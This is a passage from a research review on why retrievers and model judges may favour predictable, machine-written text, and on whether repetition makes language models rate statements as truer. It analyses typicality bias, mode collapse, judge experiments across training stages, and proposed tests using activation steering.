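| SCIDOCS | 12.8 | 12.3 | −8.4% | +19.0% |

The correction reduced accuracy only slightly on average, though the BERT retriever's score fell from 53.7 to 45.9 on TREC-COVID. It was too small on TREC-COVID, where nearly half the bias remained, and too large on SCIDOCS, where a small preference for machine text became a larger preference for human text. The effect it corrects for was estimated on web searches and evidently does not transfer precisely to scientific papers.

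Reducing the bias this way does not confirm that perplexity caused it. The estimated effect is the score gap divided by the perplexity gap, so correcting for it removes the average score gap in the data used for the estimate, whatever caused the gap. A correction based on length would do the same. Huang and colleagues reduced source bias without measuring perplexity. They calculated the average difference between the vectors of machine and human versions, then removed the component along that difference from every document's vector. Across five retrievers and five datasets, 51% of the original bias remained, compared with 65% under their implementation of the perplexity correction.

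### Relevance training as a rival explanation

Wang and colleagues describe source bias as inherent in retrievers built on language models. If so, the bias should be present before a retriever learns from relevance labels, which mark the documents that answer each query. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the original finding and then tested retrievers at different stages of training. The table shows Contriever's source bias in the top result. MS MARCO is a large collection of web queries with labeled passages, widely used to train retrievers.

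| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| Human version of the test dataset | −16.5% | +96.4% |
| Machine version of the test dataset | −57.1% | −49.7% |

Contriever ranked human text higher than machine text before it was trained on relevance labels, and how it ranked the two afterwards depended heavily on the training data. Results for the other retrievers were less consistent. On NQ320K, one ranked machine text much higher before MS MARCO training and human text slightly higher afterwards. The Contriever result is the most informative because it used a publicly released version, whereas Xion and Nejdl's own MS MARCO training made their retrievers much less accurate.

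Huang and colleagues found a similar change with another retriever, SimCSE. When trained without relevance labels, it favored human text on 13 of 14 datasets. After training on MS MARCO, it favored machine text on 13 and favored neither on the other. SimCSE is built on BERT, so starting from a language model evidently wasn't enough to create the bias toward machine text.

Their explanation is that retrievers learn from relevance labels to favor the style of relevant passages, and that machine-written text shares some of this style. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant tend to be more predictable than the rest, by about 0.21 standard deviations. Machine-written versions are more predictable than human ones by 0.27 standard deviations. Both relevant and machine-written passages also use slightly more specific vocabulary. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, 2026)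 also argues that retrievers learn general preferences for some documents from their training labels.

To test this, Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers with different kinds of wrong answers. One version used passages that had been relevant to other queries, so the right and wrong answers had a similar style. Another used unlabeled passages chosen to be difficult. They measured bias as the human share of the top five results minus the machine share, with more weight on higher ranks. The bias averaged −0.023 in the first version and −0.109 in the second. Changing the wrong answers also changed how hard the training was, and the less biased retriever was slightly less accurate, so style may not account for the whole difference.

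Perplexity could still play a role under this explanation, because predictability could be part of the style that a retriever learns to reward. The direct evidence is weak. Over 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and relevance scores, or about 0.1% of the variation at most. But most of those pairs differ in topic, which should dominate the scores. A small preference for predictable wording could still determine which of two versions of the same document ranks higher.

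Xion and Nejdl compared such versions directly. They reattached BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever, measured both versions' perplexity, and checked whether the retriever scored the more predictable one as more relevant. On SciFact, Contriever did so in 42.2% of pairs before MS MARCO training and 46.1% after, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This counts against the perplexity explanation, though a layer designed for the original BERT may measure perplexity poorly once training has changed the rest of the model.

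### From retrievers to prompted judges

A retriever is meant to score only how well a document matches a query, so when two versions contain the same information, any consistent preference between them is a bias. A judge model that prefers the more predictable version may be right if that version is also clearer. A prompt can also instruct a judge model to ignore style, which isn't possible with a standard retriever.

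The mathematical argument does not transfer easily to chatbot judges either. It concerns models that predict hidden words from the text on both sides, average their token vectors and score a document by multiplying vectors. Chatbot judges do not work this way. The explanation based on training labels is more relevant to them, since many are trained on human preferences and could learn a similar shortcut.

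Some evidence on source bias comes from tasks closer to the judge's. The monoT5 re-ranker reads the query and document together, as a judge does, and had a stronger bias on SciFact than the retrievers that encode them separately. In *AIs Favoring AIs*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other prompted models choose between products or academic papers based on descriptions written by either a human or a language model. They report that the models preferred the machine-written descriptions. But as with retrievers, this doesn't show that perplexity caused the preference.

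Researchers could test that by giving a judge several equally good rewrites of one document, all written by the same model and similar in length and vocabulary but different in perplexity.

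## Whether training gives judges a taste for predictable stories

Search models may learn their preference for machine-written text from relevance labels. Chatbots learn from labels that mark the better of two answers, and these could have a similar effect. If annotators prefer familiar answers, as research on mere exposure would suggest, training on their choices rewards a model for writing predictably. When a developer later uses the same model as a judge, it might also give predictable text higher marks. A model that had learned to write more originally would then score no higher with that judge, and might score lower.

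Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, starting with a base model that has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A few publish a copy of the model after every stage, so researchers can see when its writing or judging changes.

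### Typicality bias in preference data

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the term typicality bias for annotators' tendency to prefer the more familiar of two answers when neither is more correct. They treat the reward for an answer, meaning how much people like it, as a sum:

r(x, y) = true usefulness + α × log p(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, p is the probability a base model assigns to the answer, and ε is noise. If α is above 0, annotators reward predictable answers more than their usefulness alone would justify.

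To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then fitted a logistic regression that used the difference in average log-probability per token to predict which answer was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07.

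With an α of 0.57, an answer that is more predictable than its rival by 1 nat per token has a 64% chance of getting the higher rating. Most differences were smaller than 1 nat. The reported odds ratios imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats, and an answer with a lead of that size has a 59% chance.

Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be easier to predict. The coefficient could therefore reflect some good judgment as well as a preference for familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. That test did not control for quality, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets.

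Putting this reward into the standard formula for preference training, in which β controls how far the tuned model can move from the base model, gives

tuned probability ∝ p(y | x)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When many answers are equally useful, as with jokes about coffee, the trained model's preferences among them depend only on the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ. If the base model gives one joke twice the probability of another, a γ of 2 makes it four times as probable. A large enough γ makes the model tell the same joke almost every time, which is called mode collapse.

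The estimate of α has to be converted before it can be used to calculate γ, because it is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 per nat of average log-probability is 0.0057 per nat of total log-probability. If β is 0.1, γ is then about 1.06, whereas using 0.57 unconverted would give 6.7. Typicality bias of the measured size would therefore sharpen a model's choices only slightly in long answers.

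### How writers lose their variety

Chatbots' stories are repetitive. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined 20,000 stories from four current models and found at least one of 11 words, including names, places and professions, in 88.3% of them. In OLMo 3's post-training data, 3,053 of 78,958 stories (about 4%) contained one of these words. The models were evidently not just reproducing how often the words occurred in training. Typicality bias could contribute by amplifying small differences in probability, but so could other parts of training.

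*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much variety of meaning Olmo 3 models lost at each training stage, across 15 tasks. A version trained on the written reasoning of two other models lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and only another 4% in DPO. A version trained on more varied data had 38% less variety than the base model after fine-tuning and lost another 23% in DPO. Much of the loss therefore happened before any training on preference data, which limits how much of it typicality bias can explain.

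Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), three of four models initially gave survey answers that were 1.6 to 2.9 times as similar to one another as real respondents' answers were. Enough fine-tuning on human responses brought all four models close to the human level of similarity.

Reward models are trained on preference data, so they show its effects more directly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score 4,800 answers, and measured how predictable each answer was to each of ten language models relative to the other nine. The correlations between this relative predictability and reward averaged only about 0.1 in strength, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Some were positive and others negative, so particular models' styles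 were sometimes rewarded and sometimes penalized. Because the measure subtracts an answer's predictability to the other models, it can't detect a general preference for predictable text. The results do show that reward models can respond to the style of a particular language model.

### A judge's scores for human and machine stories

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared a model judge's ratings of 200 short stories with those of human readers. People on a Reddit forum wrote half of the stories, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other half. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, with a separate prompt for each quality. A group of 115 people rated the stories on the same scales, with about two ratings per story. Neither the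 judge nor the people were told who had written each story.

| Quality | People, human stories | People, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

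The judge gave machine stories significantly higher scores on all 11 qualities, while people did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration. On six qualities, the judge gave every machine story a 5. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but the judge, Llama, wrote none of the stories, so it is better described as a preference for machine-written prose. The preference also varies by quality. For novelty, the gap was 0.70 points in the judge's scores and 0.15 in people's, but for overall creativity the gaps were almost equal (0.10 and 0.11), perhaps because the judge had little room to score above 4.90.

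The human ratings are an imperfect standard. Of the 115 raters, 105 were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, which may have given them some of the polish of machine prose and made them harder to tell apart from the machine-written stories.

All 11 of the judge's scores fell as perplexity rose. The correlations were moderate for novelty and originality and weak for surprise and creativity. People's ratings also tended to fall, but only slightly, and the strongest correlation was −0.23. The judge's pattern could come largely from the difference between human and machine stories. If machine stories are more predictable and get higher scores for any reason, predictability will correlate with scores across the whole collection. Among the machine stories alone, the judge's scores tended to rise very slightly with perplexity,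 but nearly all were at or close to 5, so they varied little. Among the human stories, both people and the judge tended to give lower scores to less predictable ones.

This study tested one finished model, so it can't show whether the preference came from training on human choices. Researchers need to compare a judge with earlier versions of itself to find out.

### Following two model families through training

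Nik Khah and Bahreini made this comparison with two families of open models of about 7 billion parameters each. They used the OLMo-2 base model and its versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. They also used Zephyr's base model, Mistral-7B, and the Zephyr versions after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. Removing 11 empty outputs left 1,389 stories.

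The other family's base model scored each story's surprise, with the writing prompt as context. Supervised fine-tuning made both families' stories more predictable, and later training stages did not make them more so. For Zephyr, average surprise fell from 2.105 to 1.581 nats per token, a drop in perplexity from 8.2 to 4.9.

The stories also became more familiar to the family that produced them. OLMo-2's final model assigned the base model's stories 0.43 nats per token more surprisal than the base model did. It assigned the fine-tuned model's stories 0.12 nats less than the base model did, and the DPO model's stories 0.57 nats less. A model usually predicts its own samples well, which exaggerates the contrast between the first and last stages, but neither scoring model wrote the fine-tuned or DPO stories. DPO therefore made OLMo-2's stories more familiar to OLMo-2, though no more predictable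 to a model from another family.

As judges, the seven models each compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The two stories in a pair came from different training stages. For each judge, Nik Khah and Bahreini fitted the regression

p(x) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

where p(x) is the judge's probability of choosing story x over story y, averaged over both display orders. The surprise scores in this regression come from the base model of the family that wrote the stories. A negative b means that the judge favors the more predictable story when length is equal.

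When OLMo-2's base model was asked which story was better, b was −0.057. The stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 nats per token, so predictability shifted the model's choice by about 2.3 percentage points (0.057 × 0.40 ≈ 0.023). If the choice were otherwise even, the model would pick the more predictable story about 52.3% of the time.

The table shows how each model changed as a writer and as a judge. Percentages are changes from the family's base model.

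| Model | Surprise of its stories to the other family's base model | Its slope b as a judge of "better" | 95% interval for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 nats | −0.057 | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| OLMo-2 fine-tuned | −9.2% | −0.048 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 | −0.16 to +0.03 |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.069 | −0.18 to +0.03 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats | +0.024 | −0.01 to +0.06 |
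| Zephyr fine-tuned | −24.9% | +0.023 | −0.02 to +0.08 |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | +0.076 | −0.03 to +0.20 |

The slope b did not become clearly more negative from base to final, as it would have if training had given the judges a taste for predictable stories. OLMo-2's slope fell by only 0.012, or half a percentage point on an average pair, and Zephyr's rose. Only OLMo-2's base model, which had received no preference training, showed a statistically clear preference for predictable stories.

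Ten prompts are too few to rule out a small change. To see how large it could be, Nik Khah and Bahreini repeatedly resampled the prompts, recalculated the change in slope between each base judge and its trained versions, and took a one-sided 95% upper bound on movement toward predictable stories. The largest bound was about 2.7 percentage points on an average pair. It was about 5 points on pairs with a gap of 0.82 nats, which is wider than the gap in about 90% of the pairs that OLMo-2's judges compared. Nik Khah and Bahreini chose this analysis after seeing the results, and resampling only ten prompts can make such a bound too tight.

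The typicality bias in HelpSteer allows a rough comparison. With an α of 0.57, a gap of 0.40 nats would give the more predictable answer about a 56% chance of being preferred, 6 points above even. If training had added a preference of that size to a judge, the experiment would probably have detected it. But people in HelpSteer rated chatbot answers, not stories, and the probabilities came from a much larger model. Zephyr's preference labels also came from GPT-4, so its results do not directly test how human annotators' tastes affect a judge.

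A more serious problem is that each pair mixed stories from different training stages. Later-stage stories were usually more predictable, so a judge that favored them for their structure would seem to favor predictability. Equally, if judges came to dislike something else in later-stage stories, that could hide a growing taste for predictable ones. When the researchers added the difference in training stage to the regression, using only pairs of longer stories, OLMo-2's slopes for "better" went from −0.032 for the base model to −0.011, +0.009 and +0.011 after training. Because the sign depended on the adjustment, the researchers don't claim that judges prefer either more or less predictable stories. They claim only that they did not detect the predicted change.

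No judge evaluated stories from its own model family, even though training had made those stories especially familiar to it, so a trained OLMo-2 judge might still favor OLMo-2's stories over Zephyr's. The judges were also small models that answered with a single letter, and training could affect the judgments of much larger models differently.

### How training changed the judges in other ways

Before they analyzed the slopes, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that each judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. Asked which text was better, every judge chose the intact story in at least 88% of 60 pairs. The prompt contained a grammatical mistake ("the more better response"), but both fine-tuned judges also passed when it was corrected.

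When asked which text was more creative, the two base models still chose the intact story 95% and 88% of the time. OLMo-2's trained versions did so only 47% or 48% of the time, mostly because they answered "A" in both orders. Zephyr's fine-tuned version chose the scrambled text in 87% of pairs, the opposite of what a preference for predictable text would produce. The researchers suggest that it took "creative" to mean unusual, whether or not the text made sense.

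A judge that fails on scrambled words can still tell real stories apart. The same Zephyr judge preferred a story about a silver pitcher, with probability 0.87, to one that repeated its prompt and stopped mid-sentence. On intact stories, training did not increase the judges' preference for predictable text under "creative" either. OLMo-2's slope went from −0.096 at base to −0.054 at the final stage, and Zephyr's went from +0.040 to +0.120. Zephyr's apparent preference for surprising stories is uncertain, because its final slope shrank to +0.029 when its own family's base model was used to measure surprise.

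Under "creative", both models favored longer stories more strongly after training. The coefficient on log length rose from 0.005 to 0.108 for OLMo-2 and from 0.121 to 0.202 for Zephyr. With natural logarithms, doubling a story's length raised its chance of winning under OLMo-2 by about 0.3 percentage points at base and 7 at the final stage. Under "better", Zephyr's preference for longer stories also grew, but OLMo-2 increasingly favored shorter ones. The researchers had cut off stories at 220 tokens, so some of the longest ended abruptly, which could have counted against them.

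Position bias also grew with the "creative" wording. The average difference between a judge's probabilities in the two display orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr. Checking judges like these for effects of question wording, story order and story length would catch larger problems than correcting for perplexity.

### Trying to vary predictability at equal quality

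A cleaner test would use pairs of stories by the same writer at the same training stage, with similar length and quality but different predictability. If later versions of a judge increasingly chose the more predictable story, training would be the likely cause. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build such pairs with Zephyr's final model and twelve prompts. This time they used only finished stories, and neither story in a pair could be more than 25% longer than the other.

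To get pairs of stories that differed in predictability, they tried asking for an improbable story, raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, and choosing stories from ordinary output that already differed. They then rated the coherence of four pairs from each of the last two methods on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which story in a pair was less predictable. Under rules set in advance, every less predictable story had to score at least 3, with a median of at least 4.

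| Method | Average gap in surprise (nats per token) | Coherence of stories meant to be less predictable | Coherence of their partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | −0.03 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Raising temperature | +0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Selecting | +0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

Asking Zephyr for a response with a probability below 10% failed because its stories did not become less predictable. The model turned to apocalypses and hidden rooms, which a base model may well expect in such a story. *Verbalized Sampling* had more success with a related prompt, which asks a model for several answers and their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. But the paper measured how much the answers differed from one another, not how surprising each one's wording was. The prompt also worked better with more capable models.

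In one story that lost coherence at the higher temperature, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character then asks how it can be missing from the map.

Selecting from ordinary output avoids the damage that a high temperature causes, but choosing the pairs with the widest gaps exaggerates the difference, since some gaps are wide partly by chance. The researchers therefore chose pairs using half of each story's tokens and measured the gap on the other half, where it fell from 0.26 to 0.18 nats per token. For the coherence ratings, they took the widest pairs from four prompts. Two of the less predictable stories contained serious breaks in logic, but the highest-rated story in this group was also one of the less predictable ones.

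Neither method that changed predictability passed the quality test, and the researchers did not show any of the pairs to a judge. Across both sets of ratings, three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. If stories broke independently at these rates, a judge that always preferred an intact story to a broken one and otherwise chose at random would pick the more predictable story 62.5% of the time. It would appear to favor predictability strongly even though it ignored it. Eight pairs, half of them chosen as extreme cases, are too few to establish the real rates, but the calculation shows that a few broken stories could produce a larger effect than any in the main experiment.

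Measuring surprise sentence by sentence would not remove this problem. The researchers marked seven sentences that broke the logic of three stories, then checked how surprising each sentence was. Only one was in the most surprising quarter of its story, fewer than the roughly two expected by chance. Some of the most surprising sentences were openings or odd premises, such as "a deep blue river with no name". A story can therefore have a broken plot and high average surprise even when the sentences that break the plot are not the surprising ones.

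A study that rewards surprise as a sign of creativity has the same difficulty. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found that the odds of an expression being judged creative nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in log-perplexity. If 5% of expressions with average log-perplexity were judged creative, about 9% of those one standard deviation higher would be. The paper also found that the vast majority of highly novel expressions were not judged creative. A judge that gave points for surprise alone would mostly reward expressions that people do not consider creative, and could also favor incoherent stories.

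Any study that changes predictability therefore needs separate evidence that its less predictable texts are still good. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest using a stronger writer, or human-written stories with human quality ratings. With enough rated stories, researchers could pair stories that people rated equally good but that differ in predictability, then show the same pairs to a judge at every stage of its training.

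## Whether repetition makes statements seem truer to models

Repeating a statement makes it much easier for a language model to predict, because the model can copy the earlier occurrence, but doesn't change the statement's words or quality. This avoids the problem with the story experiment. If predictability makes model judges more favorable, they should rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, as people do.

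### An early test on GPT-3

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the human experiment on text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete version of GPT-3. They wrote 100 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome", and gave the same task to 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. Each participant rated 32 statements, then rated a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. The model keeps no memory between prompts, so the second prompt included the earlier statements and the model's ratings of them.

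Some ratings were for truth and others for interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was). If repetition raised ratings on every scale, the cause would be a general effect of familiarity rather than a change in belief. For each scale, Griffin and colleagues fitted a line to the average ratings of the 100 statements:

rating after exposure = rating when new + offset + tilt × (rating when new − midpoint of the scale)

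The offset is the shift for a statement that would otherwise get a middling rating. A negative tilt means that statements with high ratings gain less.

On a six-point scale, the truth offset was 0.54 for the model and 0.26 for people. Neither had a significant offset on the other three scales, so the effect seemed specific to truth. It disappeared when participants had also rated the statement for truth the first time. For the model, this may be only because it copied its earlier truth rating, which was in the prompt.

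GPT-3 also judged facts poorly. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0 out of 6, while people gave it 2.0. A model that judges facts more accurately might respond to repetition differently.

### One statement in five feeds

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) used Griffin's statements to test four newer but small models. Each model played a social media user who scrolled through five feeds of four tweets and could share, comment on or ignore each tweet. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 tweets appeared once each. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

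Bouleimen and colleagues ran this experiment with ten sets of feeds for each statement, repeating each set three times and using the same four scales as before. They tested three of the models at two sampling temperatures, but the temperature made almost no difference. They collected about 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones.

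| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment | Reading by Bouleimen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 | Illusory truth effect |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 | Mere-exposure effect |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 | Small truth effect, reversed exposure effect |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 | No truth effect, mild skepticism |

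Gemma's ratings rose on every scale, with the largest increase for truth, so Bouleimen and colleagues concluded that repetition had a specific effect on its truth judgments. Qwen's ratings rose most for importance, which they took as a sign of general familiarity.

### How well the four readings hold up

The contrast between Gemma and Qwen is weaker than it looks. Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted Griffin's simpler regression, which gave Gemma nearly equal offsets for truth (0.868) and importance (0.882) at temperature 1. A statement with a middling rating therefore gained about the same amount on both scales.

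The average shifts differ mainly because the two scales had different starting points. New statements averaged 3.78 for truth and 4.52 for importance, and statements with higher ratings gained less, especially on importance. With Gemma's tilts of −0.365 and −0.550, the regression predicts average gains of

truth: 0.868 − 0.365 × (3.78 − 4) = 0.95

importance: 0.882 − 0.550 × (4.52 − 4) = 0.60

These are close to the shifts in the table, so Gemma's larger truth shift may reflect the lower truth ratings of new statements rather than a special effect of repetition on belief.

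Gemma's truth and importance ratings also showed similar results on ten statements that Bouleimen and colleagues classed as opinions, such as "Money can buy happiness". Repetition had no significant effect on either truth (−0.10) or importance (0.00), although sentiment still rose by 0.73. Ten statements are too few to support a firm conclusion, and one of them, about one of the Emperor Trajan's campaigns, seems to be a factual claim rather than an opinion.

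"Mere exposure" describes Qwen's results only loosely, since the term refers to liking, which none of the four scales measured. The shifts also differed in size, with importance rising three times as much as sentiment. All four scales put the favorable end at 7, so a model that simply gave repeated statements higher numbers would produce a similar pattern. Reversing the truth scale, so that 1 meant "definitely true", would test for this.

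Llama's reversed exposure effect depends partly on temperature. At temperature 1 alone, the drops in importance and interest were no longer significant, leaving only the drop in sentiment and a truth gain of 0.12. GPT-5-nano's truth result is more convincing, because the 95% confidence interval for its offset ran from −0.147 to 0.020, which is compatible with only a tiny gain. Its lower interest ratings resemble boredom more than skepticism, since skepticism should also have lowered its truth ratings for the repeated statements.

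The design also can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a single exposure. The models never rated the tweets that had appeared only once, so one appearance might have had the same effect as five. A model may also have shared the repeated tweet, and its later truth rating could have been an attempt to stay consistent with having shared it. In a sample conversation, one model shared the tweet in the last two feeds.

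The particular set of feeds accounted for 25.3% of the variance in ratings, about as much as the statement itself (24.3%). Repetition, the rating scale and the choice of model together accounted for only 6.4%. The average shifts are still precise because they cover so many feeds, but little can be learned about the effect of repetition from a single rating. The study did not identify what in the feeds caused this variation.

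### Repeated words or apparent agreement

The repeated statements almost certainly became more predictable, though Bouleimen and colleagues did not measure perplexity. If a statement's surprisal averaged 4 nats per token in the first feed and 0.1 by the time of the rating, its perplexity would have fallen from 55 to 1.1. Perplexity could fall furthest for statements that were surprising at first, which could help explain why statements with low initial ratings gained most, although those ratings also had more room to rise.

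A model may instead treat repetition as a sign that many people believe the statement. The tweets carried no user names, so five copies could have come from five people. Griffin and colleagues had already suggested both kinds of explanation. A model's internal activity might indicate that a statement has appeared before and push the model toward answering "true", much as ease of processing does in people. Or the model might have learned from its training text that people often believe frequently repeated statements.

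Experiments with news reports help separate the two explanations. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. The models had no prior knowledge of these people and almost never accepted a claim without a report. The table shows how often they accepted 80 false claims after one or more reports from invented news outlets.

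| Model | One report | Three copies from three outlets | Three copies from one outlet | Three wordings from three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% |

Three copies of a claim should make it about equally predictable whether they come from one outlet or three. Llama accepted most claims when the copies came from three outlets and none when they came from one, so predictability alone can't explain its verdicts. Phi4 responded to both the repeated text and the number of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted reworded reports more often than exact copies, although exact copies should make the wording more predictable. That result fits an effect of apparent agreement between reports better than an effect of predictability.

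Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found a stronger effect of repeated text. They gave 13 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or organization, one from a government agency and the other from a social media user. Showing the user's table twice moved the models' preference by an average of 30.0 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users moved it by 33.9 points, but naming both users above a single table moved it by only 6.2, so repeating the table had a much larger effect than adding a second source.

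Schuster and colleagues compare the effect of a repeated table to the illusory truth effect. But a second copy is also a separate item in the prompt, and models may give weight to each item. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested this without repetition by presenting the same 160 words from one source, in the same order, as either one record or four. In four small open models, splitting the text increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points. The effect of a repeated table could therefore come from the extra item rather than from predictability.

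In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated an assertion up to 1,000 times in six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some answers changed almost immediately and others never did. They also proved that, in a simplified transformer with unlimited context, the influence of repetition approaches a fixed limit that depends on the question. These results count against the idea that models treat every copy as new evidence, since enough copies should then eventually change any answer. But they don't favor predictability over a limited response to apparent agreement, because perplexity can't fall below 1, so its effect could also level off.

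### Larger and reasoning models

Bouleimen and colleagues tried a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but dropped it because its answers exceeded the length limit. They contrast GPT-5-nano's result with *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), which found a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion. A discussion can introduce new arguments, so repetition may not have caused that shift.

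Metales and colleagues ran the closest test on a larger reasoning model, using Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smallest reasoning budget available. Its acceptance of false claims rose from 64% with one report to 76% with three copies, but the increase was not significant. With a note that all the copies came from one wire story, acceptance fell to zero. If the model had merely counted the copies as one report, acceptance should have stayed near 64%, so the note evidently did more than cancel the repetition. It may have led the model to treat the story as unreliable or to require a second source.

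Newer models differ in how much weight they give to independent evidence. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), changing whether reports rested on independent evidence moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0 and GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. Swapping the sources' track records, however, completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices.

The strongest models can ignore extra reports when the prompt explains how the reports are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources and told them to count only the first from each. In all 744 cases where the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities within 0.001 of those the rule implies. These were numerical problems with labeled sources. None of the experiments on larger models had them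 rate the truth of a bare statement after it was repeated several times.

### Measuring the two explanations separately

A direct test would vary predictability and apparent agreement independently. It could keep the five feeds but add account names:

| What appears in the feeds | Predictability of the statement | Apparent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One account posts the statement five times | High | Low |
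| Five accounts post it word for word | High | High |
| Five accounts post it in different words | Lower | High |
| The statement does not appear | Lowest | None |

Just before each rating, the researcher would record the log-probability of every token in the statement, given the conversation so far. This is possible with open models such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama. A regression could then estimate how much the truth rating changes with each nat of predictability and with each additional account.

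If predictability drives the effect, the five posts from one account should raise the rating about as much as the identical posts from five accounts. If apparent agreement drives it, the paraphrases should raise the rating about as much as the identical posts, even though they help less in predicting the exact words. For a stricter test, five accounts could quote the statement word for word and call it false. The statement would still be highly predictable, so a preference for predictable text should raise its truth rating, while the accounts' apparent agreement that it is false should lower it.

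## Familiarity and quality signals inside the model

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred what influences a judge from its verdicts. With an open model, they can also check whether the activations contain a signal of familiarity, then change that signal to see whether the verdict changes. No study seems to have done all of this for perplexity in a judge. Several have isolated related signals, though, and their controls and failures suggest how to design the test.

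### Reading activations and changing them

As a transformer processes a text, every layer produces a vector for every token. In Gemma 3 27B, each vector contains 5,376 numbers. Researchers often assume that a property such as truth corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, so that true statements tend to lie further along it than false ones. A simple way to find the direction is to subtract the average vector for false statements from the average vector for true ones.

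If x is an activation vector and d is a direction of length 1, the product x · d measures how far x lies along d. A probe uses such measurements to predict a property of the text. Two common interventions change them:

Steering: new x = x + α × d

Removal: new x = x − (x · d) × d

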